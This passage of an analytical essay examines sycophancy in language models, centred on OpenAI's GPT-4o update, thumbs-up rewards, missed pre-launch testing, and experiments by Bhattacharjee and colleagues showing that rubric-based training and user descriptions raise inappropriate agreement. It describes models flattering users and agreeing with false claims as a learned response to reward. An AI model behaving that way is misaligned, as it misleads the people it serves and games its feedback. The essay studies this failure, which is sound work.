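OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

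A thumbs-up rates a whole output without comparing it to another, so it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a franker reply. The rater is also the person whom a sycophantic reply would flatter. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with an open question about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy.

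OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal consisted of, so we can't conclude that the episode was a failure of coarse feedback. If the signal came from comparisons of whole answers, then one kind of whole-output judgement had been restraining the sycophancy that another kind encouraged.

Testing missed the problem partly because some of the tests resembled the reward. In a small user trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the model. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of those required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers were told to focus on tone and style, whereas OpenAI says only that some of them were more concerned about those qualities. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals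 from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update's memory features may have contributed as well. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. In a later test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the question, which raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The test involved no training, so some of the flattery users see may be unrelated to the format of the feedback.

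Highlights might not have prevented the episode. If OpenAI had asked users to mark what they liked, many might well have marked the praise. Marks from a third person asked to find unjustified praise or false statements would have been more useful. OpenAI could have tested this by asking a sample of users who clicked thumbs-up to highlight the passage that pleased them. If they had mostly highlighted useful information, that would have meant the flattery was getting credit by accident and local feedback could have removed it.

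### What developers ask people for

Lambert reports that annotators usually compare answers on a scale, such as a five-point one from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and let annotators add notes and rate the whole conversation. It then reduced each judgement to a choice between the two answers to train the reward model. Developers may therefore collect more detailed information than they use in training.

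A small contract with a supplier of human feedback data costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. Developers often throw out much of the early data. To collect highlights on this scale, a developer would have to write new instructions, train annotators to follow them and build software to use the results. Lambert lists feedback on individual tokens among the alternatives that developers have explored in less detail, and notes that it requires a more complicated set-up.

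Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes a way to get some local information from an ordinary comparison. After choosing the better answer, annotators could edit it or have the model revise it. In part of the data, the edited answer was ranked above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. The comparison between the edited and chosen answers is as local as Yu and colleagues' corrections if the edit is small, but hardly more local than any other comparison if the annotator rewrites most of the answer.

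### Scoring against written criteria

Developers can also divide a judgement by criterion instead of by passage. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a person or a model scores the whole answer on each. For the gas answer, the criteria might be that it names the three most common gases in order, contains no false statements and is brief. The answer would fail the first two and pass the third. Unlike a highlight, a rubric can penalize a missing fact directly. It doesn't show which sentence is false, although a criterion as specific as "names argon as the third gas" comes close.

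How well a rubric works depends on its wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they also wrote a rubric that favoured the opposite quality. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric, with a language model as the judge.

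After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on its opposite and 37.9 percent for a neutral judge. The difference went in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. But the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave differences in both directions.

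Comparisons could contain the same bias, but finding it there took a statistical analysis of thousands of pairs. A developer can find the line about contentious corrections by reading the rubric and then delete it.

### What outsiders can learn

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes one reward in unusual detail but lists only the questions that the others address, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. It omits who judges each question and whether they judge whole answers or parts of them. This evidence therefore doesn't rule out that some large developers use highlights.

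This secrecy limits what anyone can infer from released models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that, when given no description of the user, the models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2 to 47.9 percent. If all 14 had learned mainly from whole-output judgements, the low end of that range would show that such judgements are compatible with very little sycophancy. But outsiders don't know which feedback format each model was trained on, and even if they did, differences in size, fine-tuning data and the other rewards used in training could also explain the range.

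Developers can train the same model with and without one source of feedback and compare the results, which outsiders can't do. OpenAI says that each change in its April update looked beneficial when tested individually. But it had no launch test for sycophancy, so those results could not show which change was making the model more sycophantic.
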